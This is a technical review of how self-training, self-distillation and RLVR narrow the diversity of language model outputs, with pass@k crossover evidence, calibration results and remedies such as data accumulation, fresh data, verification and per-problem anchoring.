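The researchers first tested this on a toy problem with 100 possible actions, where two separate groups of 25 earned a reward. Self-distillation settled on whichever group the starting model slightly preferred, at every KL penalty strength they tried. GRPO kept both groups as long as it had some KL penalty.

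They then trained Qwen3-1.7B to find paths through small graphs. Each route from the start passes through items of one kind, such as birds or fruits, and several routes reach the target. In the training graphs, some valid routes were short and others long, so a model could succeed by always taking the short ones. The self-distilled model did well on a single attempt, and on larger graphs it had the best pass@1. But further attempts solved few new problems, and its 64 answers to a question used fewer kinds of route than the GRPO model's did. It also failed almost completely on graphs with some broken routes, which require a model to find alternatives.

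The students' routes remained uniform even when the researchers replaced the students' own correct answers with increasingly diverse sets of correct demonstrations from other models. The bias therefore does not come only from the student choosing its own demonstrations, although that adds to it.

On multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, the averages were as follows.

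| | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@16 | Olmo-3-7B, pass@1 | Olmo-3-7B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7% | 78.7% | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4% | 78.5% | 68.7% | 75.3% |

Self-distillation did better on single attempts and worse on 16, except in materials science with Olmo, where it did better on both. These results are weaker evidence than those from the graph task, where a lucky guess is much less likely. A model that guesses at random among four options finds the right one within 16 attempts 99% of the time, so a high pass@16 may partly reflect varied guesses.

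The derivation assumes a fixed teacher, but in practice the teacher is updated from the student. Zucchet and Linderman tested how much this matters by training Olmo 3 7B on the chemistry questions. When the teacher was always the latest student, entropy collapsed. Using a slow-moving average of past students as the teacher prevented the collapse and worked almost like a frozen teacher. Without a frozen or slow-moving teacher, the sharpening compounds, as it does when the scorer in a likelihood filter is updated.

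Reverse KL also led to collapse, even with the slow-moving teacher, while divergences closer to forward KL kept entropy up. Each setting was run once, and accuracy differed by only a few points among those where entropy didn't collapse. Developers seem to have discovered this by trial and error. According to Zucchet and Linderman, one published self-distillation method describes reverse KL in its paper but uses forward KL in its code.

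## Checking whether the model has learned or only narrowed

Suppose a base model solves one problem on 50% of its attempts and a harder one on 5%. After self-training, it solves the easier problem 90% of the time and never solves the harder one. Its pass@1 rises from 0.28 to 0.45, but its pass@64 falls from 0.98 to 0.50, because the base model nearly always solved both problems within 64 attempts and the trained model solves only the easier one. The base model has the higher pass@k from three attempts onward, a reversal that researchers call a crossover.

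A test with one answer per problem would count this training as a success. Comparing pass@k over a range of $k$ also shows the loss of coverage. To estimate it, researchers draw $n$ answers to each problem, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all groups of $k$ draws that contain at least one correct answer. With four draws and one correct answer, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate for $k=2$ is 0.5.

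### Reweighting alone loses nothing

Most of the evidence on crossovers comes from reinforcement learning on checked answers. This evidence applies to self-training because such reinforcement learning also uses the model's own samples, and a yes/no reward only changes their weights. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal model's odds of a correct answer are $e^{1/\beta}$ times the base model's on every problem. Every problem the base model can solve becomes easier, so ideal training would never cause a crossover.

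Sharpening can cause one. Yang (2026), in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, gives a formula for training that also raises the base model's probabilities to a power $\alpha$. If $p$ is the chance of solving a problem before training and $q$ the chance afterwards, then

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\alpha\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+h+\frac1\beta,\qquad h=\ln\frac{\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi(y\mid\text{correct})^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y\ \text{wrong}}\pi(y\mid\text{wrong})^{\alpha}}.$$

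The term $h$ is low when the model's mistakes concentrate on one wrong answer. Take two problems that the base model solves 10% of the time, each with a single correct answer. On the first, its wrong answers are all the same, and on the second, they are spread evenly over 90 possibilities. With $\alpha=2$ and a reward that multiplies the odds of a correct answer by five, the model's success rate falls to 6% on the first problem and rises to 85% on the second.

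### Base models that overtake

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the crossover the central evidence in this debate. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 base models with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on mathematics problems, giving both the same prompts without worked examples. The trained models did better with few attempts, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts per problem.

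With so many attempts, a model may reach a correct number by luck, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest GSM8K questions, those a model answered correctly in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved 25 of these, 24 of them with valid reasoning in at least one solution. The trained model had also solved 25, 23 of them with valid reasoning in at least one solution, so lucky guesses did not favour the base model. The researchers also report crossovers in programming, where it is nearly impossible to guess a program that passes every test.

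Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce the trained model's solutions, and that training only made them more frequent. But they found that distillation from a stronger teacher can add new ways of solving problems.

A year earlier, *Progress or Regress?* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2024) reported a similar trade-off in self-training loops. Accuracy rose on four benchmarks and levelled off after four or five rounds, while solutions became less varied and performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem declined. The paper called this "self-improvement reversal". Havrilla and colleagues saw variety grow at first, perhaps because they pooled the data from all rounds and restarted from the base model, whereas Wu and colleagues kept training the latest model on its latest samples.

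### When a gain must have a cost

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that under certain conditions, every gain in pass@1 makes some problem harder. In the paper's mathematical model, a language model chooses among several solution strategies with the same probabilities for every problem. Training favours the strategies with the highest average success. The main assumption is that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Any shift in the probabilities lowers at least one strategy's share, and the problems that depend on that strategy become harder.

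Suppose strategy A always solves eight of ten problems, strategy B always solves the other two, and neither works on the other's problems. Training raises the share of attempts that use A from 60% to 90%. Pass@1 rises from 56% to 74%, but the success rate per attempt on B's problems falls from 40% to 10%. With three or more attempts per problem, the base model is expected to solve more problems than the trained model.

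To guarantee that the base model eventually overtakes, Liu must also assume that the hardest problems can be solved only by strategies with below-average success. In the example, that strategy is B. If one of A's eight problems is instead so difficult that A solves it only 10% of the time, training raises the success rate on this problem, now the hardest, from 6% to 9%. The base model then leads from the third attempt to the 27th, and the trained model leads again from the 28th. A comparison at a single value of $k$ could therefore favor either model, depending on the value chosen.

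Narrowing can help even when each strategy is the best on some problem. Liu gives an example with two specialists and a generalist that does almost as well as each specialist on that specialist's own problems. Shifting probability from both specialists to the generalist raises the average success rate without lowering it on any problem.

The strongest restriction is that the model must use the same mix of strategies on every problem. Liu also proves that if the model could learn each problem separately, and training followed the exact gradient, no problem would become harder. Real language models fall between these two cases because they can partly learn which problems call for which strategy. The theorem therefore shows how a crossover can arise, but not that every language model must have one.

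### A trained model that stays ahead

*ProRL* (2025) argued that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities if it runs long enough and on varied tasks. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that prolonged training made the most additional problems solvable where the starting model was weak.

Wang and colleagues' own experiment fits that pattern. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications of programming problems in the proof language Lean. On 300 test problems, the trained model scored higher than its starting model at every $k$, with 96.3% against 85.7% at $k=256$. It solved 33 problems that the starting model missed in 256 attempts, and missed one that the starting model solved.

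The comparison starts from a model that had already been fine-tuned on specifications from other AI models and put through three rounds of expert iteration, not from the base model. The trained model's lead shrank from 13.0 points at $k=128$ to 10.6 at $k=256$, though at $k=256$ it had only 11 problems left to solve. The check relied partly on judgments by language models. Two of the researchers reviewed 100 accepted specifications by hand and confirmed 90.

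The reward also gave partial credit for progress, such as a specification that compiled but failed its tests. In 37% of the groups of attempts at writing a specification, no attempt passed every stage. The model would have learned nothing from those groups with a yes/no reward, but partial credit distinguished better attempts from worse ones in 88% of them. The model also practised repairing its failures with the compiler's error messages.

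The result is compatible with Liu's theorem, which does not apply when one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. Writing Lean that compiles is close to such a strategy, because every specification requires it. During training, the share of attempts that failed to compile fell from 49% to 16%. Competition mathematics may offer fewer improvements that help on every problem.

### Token limits and chance

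The limit on answer length can affect whether a crossover appears. Evaluators usually stop a model after a fixed number of tokens and mark an unfinished answer wrong. This puts the model that writes longer answers, often the base model, at a disadvantage.

Yang compared DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with its base model on the same 1,000 problems under three limits. The last two columns show DeepScaleR's lead in percentage points.

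| Token limit | Unfinished answers, base | Unfinished answers, trained | Lead at $k=1$ | Lead at the largest $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 ($k=64$) |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 ($k=256$) |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 ($k=64$) |

The shortest limit hid the crossover and more than doubled the apparent gain at one attempt. In a test on programming problems, however, lowering the limit from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 made two trained models fall behind their base model at every $k$, although they had led it at one attempt under the longer limit.

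Chance can also produce an apparent crossover. Estimates at neighbouring values of $k$ reuse the same answers, so they rise and fall together, and separate error bars at each $k$ cannot show that the lead changed. Yang computed an error band for the whole curve of differences between the two models. A crossover counts only if the entire band is above zero at some $k$ and below zero at a larger one.

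At limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one of nine public models met this standard, and only narrowly. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine as evidence. All four appeared to cross, but just one passed the test, and its result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

The crossovers could still be real despite these failures, because the test often misses small losses. In a simulation based on ProRL's results at 16,000 tokens, it detected the loss only 21% of the time. Yang ran a cleaner comparison, with 1,060 competition problems absent from DeepScaleR's training data, a limit of 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, DeepScaleR and ProRL, had real crossovers. ProRL led its base model by 11.4 points at one attempt and trailed it by 2.1 points at 128. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no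 reliable loss.

Prolonged training thus did not prevent ProRL from losing coverage on these problems, although it may still have expanded what the model can do in other domains. Even in the genuine crossovers, coverage fell by only about 2 points, while single-attempt scores rose by 8 to 11 points.

Yang also trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B in several ways and tested each version on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model after roughly 200 attempts and had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems by the end. A version fine-tuned on reference solutions solved 24 more than the base model. Those solutions came from outside the model, so this comparison cannot show that imitation preserves coverage better than reinforcement learning when both use the model's own answers.

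### Problems that the trained model stops solving

In the 1,060-problem test, ProRL never solved 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once in 128 attempts, and it solved 11 that the base model had never solved. For DeepScaleR, the counts were 33 and 12. Training could have opposite effects on problems with the same initial success rate. The base model solved each of two competition problems 14 times in 128 attempts, but ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other never.

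On the lost problems, the two models nearly always finished their solutions, and on average more than half of each model's answers to a problem were the same wrong answer. Yang's formula predicts this repetition when the base model's mistakes are concentrated. In half the cases, the repeated answer was the base model's most common mistake. ProRL often still gave that answer when Yang supplied the beginning of a correct solution. Given the first 4,096 tokens, it reached the correct answer only 17% of the time.

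Yang reports that removing the lost problems from the test eliminates every crossover. This is weak evidence, because removing every problem that only the base model solved guarantees that the trained model isn't behind at the largest $k$. Some losses must also be luck, since a rarely solved problem can go unsolved in a second set of 128 attempts even without training. Fresh samples are stronger evidence. Of 22 problems that ProRL had lost in an earlier test, it still failed 13 after 4,352 attempts at each.

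### What an untrained model appears to learn

Chance can make an untrained model appear to have changed. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared three rounds of self-training on Qwen3-8B with an untrained copy, using the same tests.

The researchers first tested the untrained copy twice on the same 200 problems, taking its single most likely answer each time. In the second run it seemed to have learned six problems and forgotten nine, though the model had not changed. Most of the differences arose because servers process many requests together, which slightly alters the arithmetic. When the researchers sent one request at a time, 2% of the right-or-wrong verdicts still changed.

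Another common test counts the problems that the base model never solved in 128 attempts and the trained model solves at least once. By this test, the untrained copy "learned" 7 of 25 competition problems, purely by chance. A problem with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of yielding no success in 128 attempts and a 47% chance of yielding at least one in the next 128, so about a quarter of such problems would look newly solved.

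Xu and colleagues instead pooled 11 tests of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 attempts per problem, and checked statistically whether each problem's success rate had risen after training. With this method, the untrained model no longer showed any gains. They used 60 problems from AIME, an American high-school competition. The last column counts improvements among the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

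| Source of the training answers | Change in accuracy, in points | Rarely solved problems that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, filtered by majority vote (three runs) | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Own answers, filtered by an answer key | +1.8 | 2 |
| Answers from a stronger model (three runs) | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |

The amount of training data was similar in all cases. Distillation produced a larger overall gain, and it helped on rarely solved problems even more than that gain would predict. On the ten problems the base model had never solved, the difference was too small to be conclusive. The study also covered only three short rounds with one model, so longer self-training might still lead to gains on harder problems.

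Self-training also made the model forget how to solve some problems. Xu and colleagues chose 1,163 problems that the base model solved only some of the time. After training with an answer key, the model went from mostly solving 106 of them to mostly failing them. The same procedure found about 8 such drops for the untrained model. More than half of the 106 drops were larger than any change they saw in the untrained model. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 points in the same run, which hid these losses.

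Measurements taken inside the loop can also be misleading. In a reinforcement-learning run with majority votes as the reward, the share of votes that were correct rose from 78% to 85% between two updates. Over the same period, the share of test answers that hit the token limit rose from 47% to 96%, because the model had started repeating itself endlessly.

### Confidence after filtered rounds

A model can also narrow by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Evaluators group the answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its number of answers. Suppose a model is 90% confident in half of its answers and gets 70% of them right. It is 60% confident in the other half and gets 60% of them right. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so its calibration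 error is 0.10.

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after post-training. The evidence on whether self-training loops also reduce calibration is mixed. In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of self-taught reasoning (STaR) on competition mathematics with six models. They measured confidence by asking each model whether its finished solution was correct and recording the probability of "yes" relative to "no".

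| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, STaR | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, STaR | Calibration error, EPICAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 | 0.415 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
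| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

In Yeom and colleagues' results, Qwen3-4B is the only model whose calibration became much worse after training on only correct solutions, though they describe the harm to calibration from such training as substantial. Llama-3-8B's calibration hardly changed, but neither did its accuracy. Qwen3-8B gained 3.7 points of accuracy and became slightly better calibrated.

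Even for Qwen3-4B, the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 68% to 77%. Its calibration error therefore came partly from the general level of its confidence, and rescaling with a temperature reduced that error from 0.273 to 0.154. These figures measure a model's confidence in a finished solution, which can change independently of how varied its solutions are.

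The last column shows results for the paper's own method, which also trains the model to label its solutions as right or wrong, including the wrong ones that STaR discards. Its calibration error was lower than STaR's on four models and higher on the two smallest.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported growing overconfidence under three methods of self-improvement, but their study provides little evidence about self-training. In two of the methods, the model reviews and rewrites its answers without its weights changing. The third fine-tunes the model on an outside dataset, which improved the calibration of Llama-2 but worsened that of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Sumit and colleagues' unfiltered loop is more direct evidence that repeated training on a model's own answers can shift its confidence while accuracy stays flat.

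### What each measure of variety misses

Entropy falls whether a model drops wrong answers or good ones. It can also stay high if the model keeps rephrasing the same solution. The number of distinct final answers can also fall because the model has dropped wrong ones. In Yang's experiment, GRPO reduced the average number of different answers per problem from 18 to about 4. Mathematics problems usually have one correct answer, so most of the answers that disappeared must have been wrong.

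Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, avoid this by measuring variety only among valid answers. If $V$ is the set of valid answers and $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over them, their measure is

$$\frac{e^{H}}{|V|}.$$

The score equals 1 when all valid answers are equally likely. A model that names the odd primes below ten in a 70/20/10 ratio scores 0.74. At 98/1/1 the score is 0.37, and a model that always says 7 scores 0.33. For open-ended tasks such as stories, nobody can list every valid answer, so researchers compare samples by their wording or by numerical representations of their meaning.

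Counting distinct strategies comes closer to measuring what matters in problem-solving, but someone must decide when two solutions use the same strategy. The count also grows with the number of samples, and it can include strategies that don't work.

Pass@k ignores variety among correct answers. A model that has memorised one solution per problem gets the same perfect score as one that can solve each problem in ten ways. Pass@k also barely distinguishes between success rates far below $1/k$. With 256 attempts, a model will usually fail both a problem it solves once in a thousand attempts and one it solves once in 100,000. More attempts also give the check more chances to accept a wrong answer. If each wrong answer has a 1% chance of passing, a model that gets all 256 attempts wrong still has a 92% chance of being credited with solving the problem.

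Severe narrowing tends to show up in several measures at once. When Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model on its own outputs to match a larger teacher, the smaller model's entropy per token fell by 97%. Nearly identical answers appeared on 41% of the problems, up from 0.3%. On one set of basic problems, pass@1 rose from 39.8% to 44.7% while pass@4 fell from 75.9% to 63.0%.

### Small losses per token

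A small loss of variety at each token can add up to a large loss over a whole answer. The entropy of an answer, $H$, is the sum of the average entropies of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If training lowers the entropy by 0.01 nats per token, the entropy of a 500-token answer falls by 5 nats, and the effective number of answers, $e^H$, falls by a factor of about 148.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that when a language model's ranking mixes valid and invalid tokens, sampling with a strict cutoff on unlikely tokens removes some valid ones at each choice. These losses compound, so keeping 95% of the valid continuations at each of 100 choices would leave only 0.6% of the valid answers reachable.

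The other theorem concerns temperature and assumes that the valid tokens rank first and that probabilities fall by a constant factor from one rank to the next. Under these assumptions, requiring nearly all answers to be valid reduces the variety measure by at least about half with every position that offers a choice. When Olmo-3-7B was asked for random digits in a test, the conflict between validity and variety grew as the sequences became longer. These theorems are about sampling, but the losses multiply in the same way when training sharpens the probabilities.

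Much of the lost variety may be in the wording, which matters little for a mathematics problem but a lot for a story. A per-token average doesn't show whether the loss matters.

### A checklist for judging a run

- Put untrained copies of the model through the same tests. Xu and colleagues needed about nine repeats before one of their estimates settled down.
- Plot pass@k for both models on the same problems, up to the largest number of attempts that matters in use. Once there are enough attempts to reach that number, spend any remaining budget on more problems.
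- Report how many answers from each model hit the token limit, and raise the limit if the shares are large or unequal.
- Count the problems gained and lost separately, and draw fresh samples for the ones that seem lost.
- Repeat the training with at least three random seeds.
- Read some of the accepted solutions to the hardest problems.
- Compare confidence with accuracy on new questions, before and after training.
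- Measure variety among correct answers only, and over whole answers as well as per token.

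## Choices that slow or stop the narrowing

Developers can counter narrowing at every step of the loop, from choosing the training data to deciding when to stop. Most remedies need extra data or computation, and some preserve wrong answers along with good ones.

### Keeping the old data

In most collapse experiments, each round's generated data replaces all earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared this with accumulation, which adds each new batch to the original data and all earlier batches.

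Estimating an average shows why accumulation helps. Suppose the average of the original data misses the truth by $e_1$. The model then generates an equally large batch around its estimate, and chance shifts the average of that batch by a further $e_2$. If the new batch replaces the old data, the total error is $e_1+e_2$. If it joins the old data, it makes up only half of the pool, so the error is $e_1+e_2/2$. The next batch makes up a third. After $t$ batches the errors are

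$$\text{replace: } e_1+e_2+\dots+e_t,\qquad \text{accumulate: } e_1+\frac{e_2}{2}+\dots+\frac{e_t}{t}.$$

If the shifts are independent and each has variance $v$, the expected squared error after $t$ batches is $tv$ when each batch replaces the last. When the batches accumulate, it is $v(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2})$, which never exceeds $\frac{\pi^2}{6}v$, or about $1.64v$. After ten batches, these are $10v$ and $1.55v$. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove the same result for linear regression.

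Generating more data without keeping the old data is less effective. If batch $t$ is $t$ times as large as the first but replaces all earlier data, the squared error is $v(1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots)$, which still grows without limit, though slowly. The error stays bounded if the batches grow faster, for example in proportion to $t^2$, but then the tenth batch must be 100 times as large as the first. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) works out how large the synthetic samples must be to prevent collapse, and shows that a large bias in the fitting method makes collapse start much sooner.

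Accumulation also slows the random loss of answers. If the pool holds $k$ batches of $n$ samples, including the new batch, each round multiplies the average diversity by $1-\frac{1}{nk^2}$ instead of $1-\frac1n$. With ten new samples per round, the diversity of the 70/20/10 model falls to 43% after ten rounds instead of 16%, and then barely changes.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested accumulation on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. The loss on test stories rose from round to round when each round's outputs replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the protection came from keeping a fixed outside source and did not depend on human-written text. In a test with pictures of faces, accumulation only slowed the decline. The generated faces still varied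 in major features such as gender, but details such as glasses disappeared.

The main cost is computation. Ten rounds of accumulation process 55 batches of data instead of 10.

### Adding fresh data

In a growing pool, the original data's share shrinks toward zero. A developer can instead make a fixed share $\alpha$ of every training set fresh real data. If each round adds an error $d$ and carries over a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the earlier error, the total after $t$ rounds is

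$$d\,\big[1+(1-\alpha)+(1-\alpha)^2+\dots\big]=d\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^t}{\alpha}.$$

Without fresh data, the error grows to $td$. With 10% fresh data it never exceeds $10d$, and with 50% it never exceeds $2d$. The same factor appears in a general error bound in *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They conclude that any constant share of real data keeps the error under control if a small change to the original dataset has only a small effect on later models. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports an earlier finding by Bertrand and colleagues that training is stable if the synthetic share is small.

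A bounded error can still be large. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. They measured error by a divergence that grows with the square of small deviations, so an error made $m$ rounds ago has weight $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of fresh data in each round. With 10% fresh data, an error still has 12% of its original weight after ten rounds, whereas with 50% it drops to 25% after one round.

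In one 20-round experiment on data with several clusters, the models' samples dispersed with 10% fresh data, spread moderately but kept their structure with 50%, and stayed stable with 90%. These models drifted by spreading out, so the percentages are a poor guide to how much fresh data would stop a language model from narrowing.

*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that fresh data cannot remove all drift, even if every model learns perfectly. Diffusion samplers stop slightly before the noise is gone, which leaves a faint blur, and each round of training on generated data adds more. Fine structure disappears fastest, and nearby clusters can merge. A larger share of fresh data weakens this effect, but eliminating the build-up requires stopping the sampler later in each round than in the one before.

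Fresh data is also hard to obtain. Fu and colleagues note that the supply of public data is nearly exhausted, and for very hard problems there may be few human solutions. Samples from the base model are always available, but they preserve its bad answers as well as its good ones, as does the floor in Ferbach and colleagues' theory. Real data can be unrepresentative. A hospital's records cover only its own patients, so training on more of them shifts the model toward that group.

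### Asking for different approaches

Raising the temperature changes a model's wording more reliably than its approach. Gurung and colleagues instead had Qwen3-4B plan several approaches to a programming problem before solving it. In one method, the model lists approaches and estimates how likely it would be to use each. In the other, called GROOT, it builds a tree of the main decisions and picks different paths through it. The model then writes a full solution for each approach in response to a separate prompt. The training examples leave out the instruction, so the model learns to produce these solutions from the problem alone.

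The researchers used problems that the base model had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four draws per problem, GROOT solved 155 of 1,833 training problems and ordinary sampling solved 42. They estimate that ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1.5 would need about 26 draws per problem to match GROOT. After one round of training on correct solutions, the models scored as follows on equally hard problems from two other benchmarks.

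| Source of training solutions | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary sampling, 4 draws | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary sampling, 64 draws, temperature 1.5 | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| GROOT, 4 draws | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| Listed approaches, 4 draws | 1.8% | 17.5% |

Most of the gain didn't depend on correctness: with only incorrect solutions from the two planning methods, pass@64 was still 12.8% and 14.8%.

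The planning step requires one extra call per problem. A model can only list approaches it already knows, and the study covers a single round, so it does not show whether the lists themselves would become repetitive in a longer loop. When the researchers continued with reinforcement learning, pass@64 rose to 18.0% for the GROOT model but fell to 16.0% for the other model.

### Adjusting the sampling each round

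The best temperature can change as a model sharpens. *B-STAR* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) measured this sharpening over nine rounds of self-training on competition mathematics. Mistral-7B generated 32 solutions per problem at a temperature of 1, and each round continued training the latest model. When the filter checked only final answers, the share of correct solutions with distinct equations fell sharply.

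They then let the loop choose its own settings. If a filter keeps $n$ solutions to a problem, $c$ of them correct and distinct, and the developer wants $m$ such solutions, the score of a setting is

$$\min\!\left(\frac{c}{m},1\right)\cdot\frac{c}{n}.$$

With a target of eight distinct correct solutions, keeping only four scores 0.5, while keeping 16 solutions, 12 of them correct and distinct, scores 0.75. Before each round, the loop tests several temperatures and filter thresholds on 600 training problems and uses the best pair.

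The chosen temperature was 0.5 in the first round, 1.0 in the fourth and mostly 1.1 from the fifth onward. A low temperature helps a weak model find correct solutions, but once training has sharpened the model, it takes a higher temperature to keep its correct solutions varied. The threshold loosened slightly after the first round and then stayed the same.

| Training | GSM8K pass@1 | GSM8K pass@32 | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@32 |
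|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 36.6% | 88.5% | 17.0% | 60.8% |
| Fixed settings, answer key | 44.0% | 88.1% | 23.0% | 57.2% |
| Fixed settings, answer key and step scores | 46.8% | 91.4% | 23.2% | 62.6% |
| Adjusted settings, answer key and step scores | 53.8% | 93.6% | 27.8% | 67.2% |

Training with the answer key alone raised pass@1 on MATH but lowered pass@32. Adding scores from a second model that judges each step of a solution prevented that loss, and adjusting the settings raised both measures. Adjusting only the temperature gave most of the gain on GSM8K (53.1%) but less than half on MATH (25.0%).

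Choosing the settings takes little computation, but the method needs an answer key and, for mathematics, a model trained to score solution steps. With the stronger Llama-3.1-8B, the method beat the best alternative by only 1.4 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MATH.

### How good the check must be

A check that passes correct answers more often than wrong ones improves a model at first, but the check's systematic mistakes compound over repeated rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) examines this problem in linear regression. An outside verifier, a person or a better model, prevents collapse because it adds information. But in the long run the model converges to the verifier's own estimate, so unless the verifier is perfect, early gains level off and can reverse.

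Suppose the true value is 10, the model's estimate is 8, and the verifier is biased toward values near 11. If each round halves the distance between the estimate and 11, the estimates are 8, 9.5, 10.25, 10.6 and 10.8. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then climbs toward 1 as further rounds make the estimate converge on the verifier's mistaken value.

The check must also be strict enough to catch the errors the model still makes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) therefore measures the verifier's threshold against the model's initial error, which is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ parameters and $n$ training examples. If the threshold allows much larger errors, almost every output passes and the model learns little from the check.

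### Confidence filters and biased references

Two theorems about filtering seem to conflict. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its outputs with its own confidence scores, without outside validation. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves that filtering can cause collapse even when the data accumulates.

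Qiao and colleagues consider institutions such as hospitals and banks, which cannot pool their data. Each one checks generated samples against its own incomplete records, which favours samples that look like local data and rejects rare cases that matter elsewhere. Feng and colleagues had earlier used a similar filter, but they kept the outputs whose wording best matched the true answers rather than incomplete records.

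In the mathematical model, a Gaussian is refitted to a growing pool, and each round adds only the new samples closest to a fixed target. Suppose the target lies at the centre and the filter keeps the closest half. The kept samples have 14% of the current variance. If they are the $k$-th equal batch in the pool, the variance becomes

$$V_{\text{new}}=V\left(1-\frac{0.86}{k}\right).$$

After ten batches, 15% of the variance remains, and after 100, about 2% remains. Accumulation without the filter would have preserved most of the variance. With the filter, the variance falls toward zero as a power of the number of rounds, which is slower than the collapse under replacement.

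The difference depends largely on what the score measures. Filtering by confidence can stop errors from growing only if confidence distinguishes good samples from bad ones; otherwise it keeps a random subset. Qiao and colleagues assume a score that peaks at one point, so a good sample far from that point scores lower than an average one near it. A model's likelihood can behave the same way, since it is highest at the mode.

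The filter's cutoff also affects the narrowing. Qiao and colleagues keep a fixed fraction of samples in every round, so the filter always removes some, however good they are. A filter with an absolute standard stops removing samples once they all meet it. The original data also makes up a shrinking share of their pool. Including a fixed share of representative data in each round would keep the variance above a minimum.

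Preventing errors from growing does not guarantee variety either. In Qiao and colleagues' theorem, the distance between the model and the original distribution levels off at a finite value, even though the variance goes to zero. Gerstgrasser and colleagues warn that researchers use "model collapse" for at least four things, including error that grows without limit and convergence to a few modes.

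Qiao and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which several institutions build a shared reference without exchanging raw records. This reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments, but it requires the institutions to cooperate.

### Protecting the problems a model rarely solves

Making fewer passes over the data in the fit step, or using a loss that gives less weight to confident tokens, slows narrowing on every problem. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) applies protection against narrowing only to problems where correct answers are rare. The experiments use GRPO instead of log-loss training.

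If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains no correct answer 92% of the time. GRPO then provides no training signal from that problem, but updates from other problems keep narrowing the model's answers and can eliminate the rare solution before training reinforces it.

Zhou's method, per-problem base anchoring, draws eight answers to each problem from a frozen copy of the base model. If at least one is correct, GRPO trains on the problem as usual. If none is correct, training applies only a KL penalty that keeps the model's answers to that problem close to the base model's. The results for Qwen2.5-7B on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems are averages over three training runs.

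| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 39.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |

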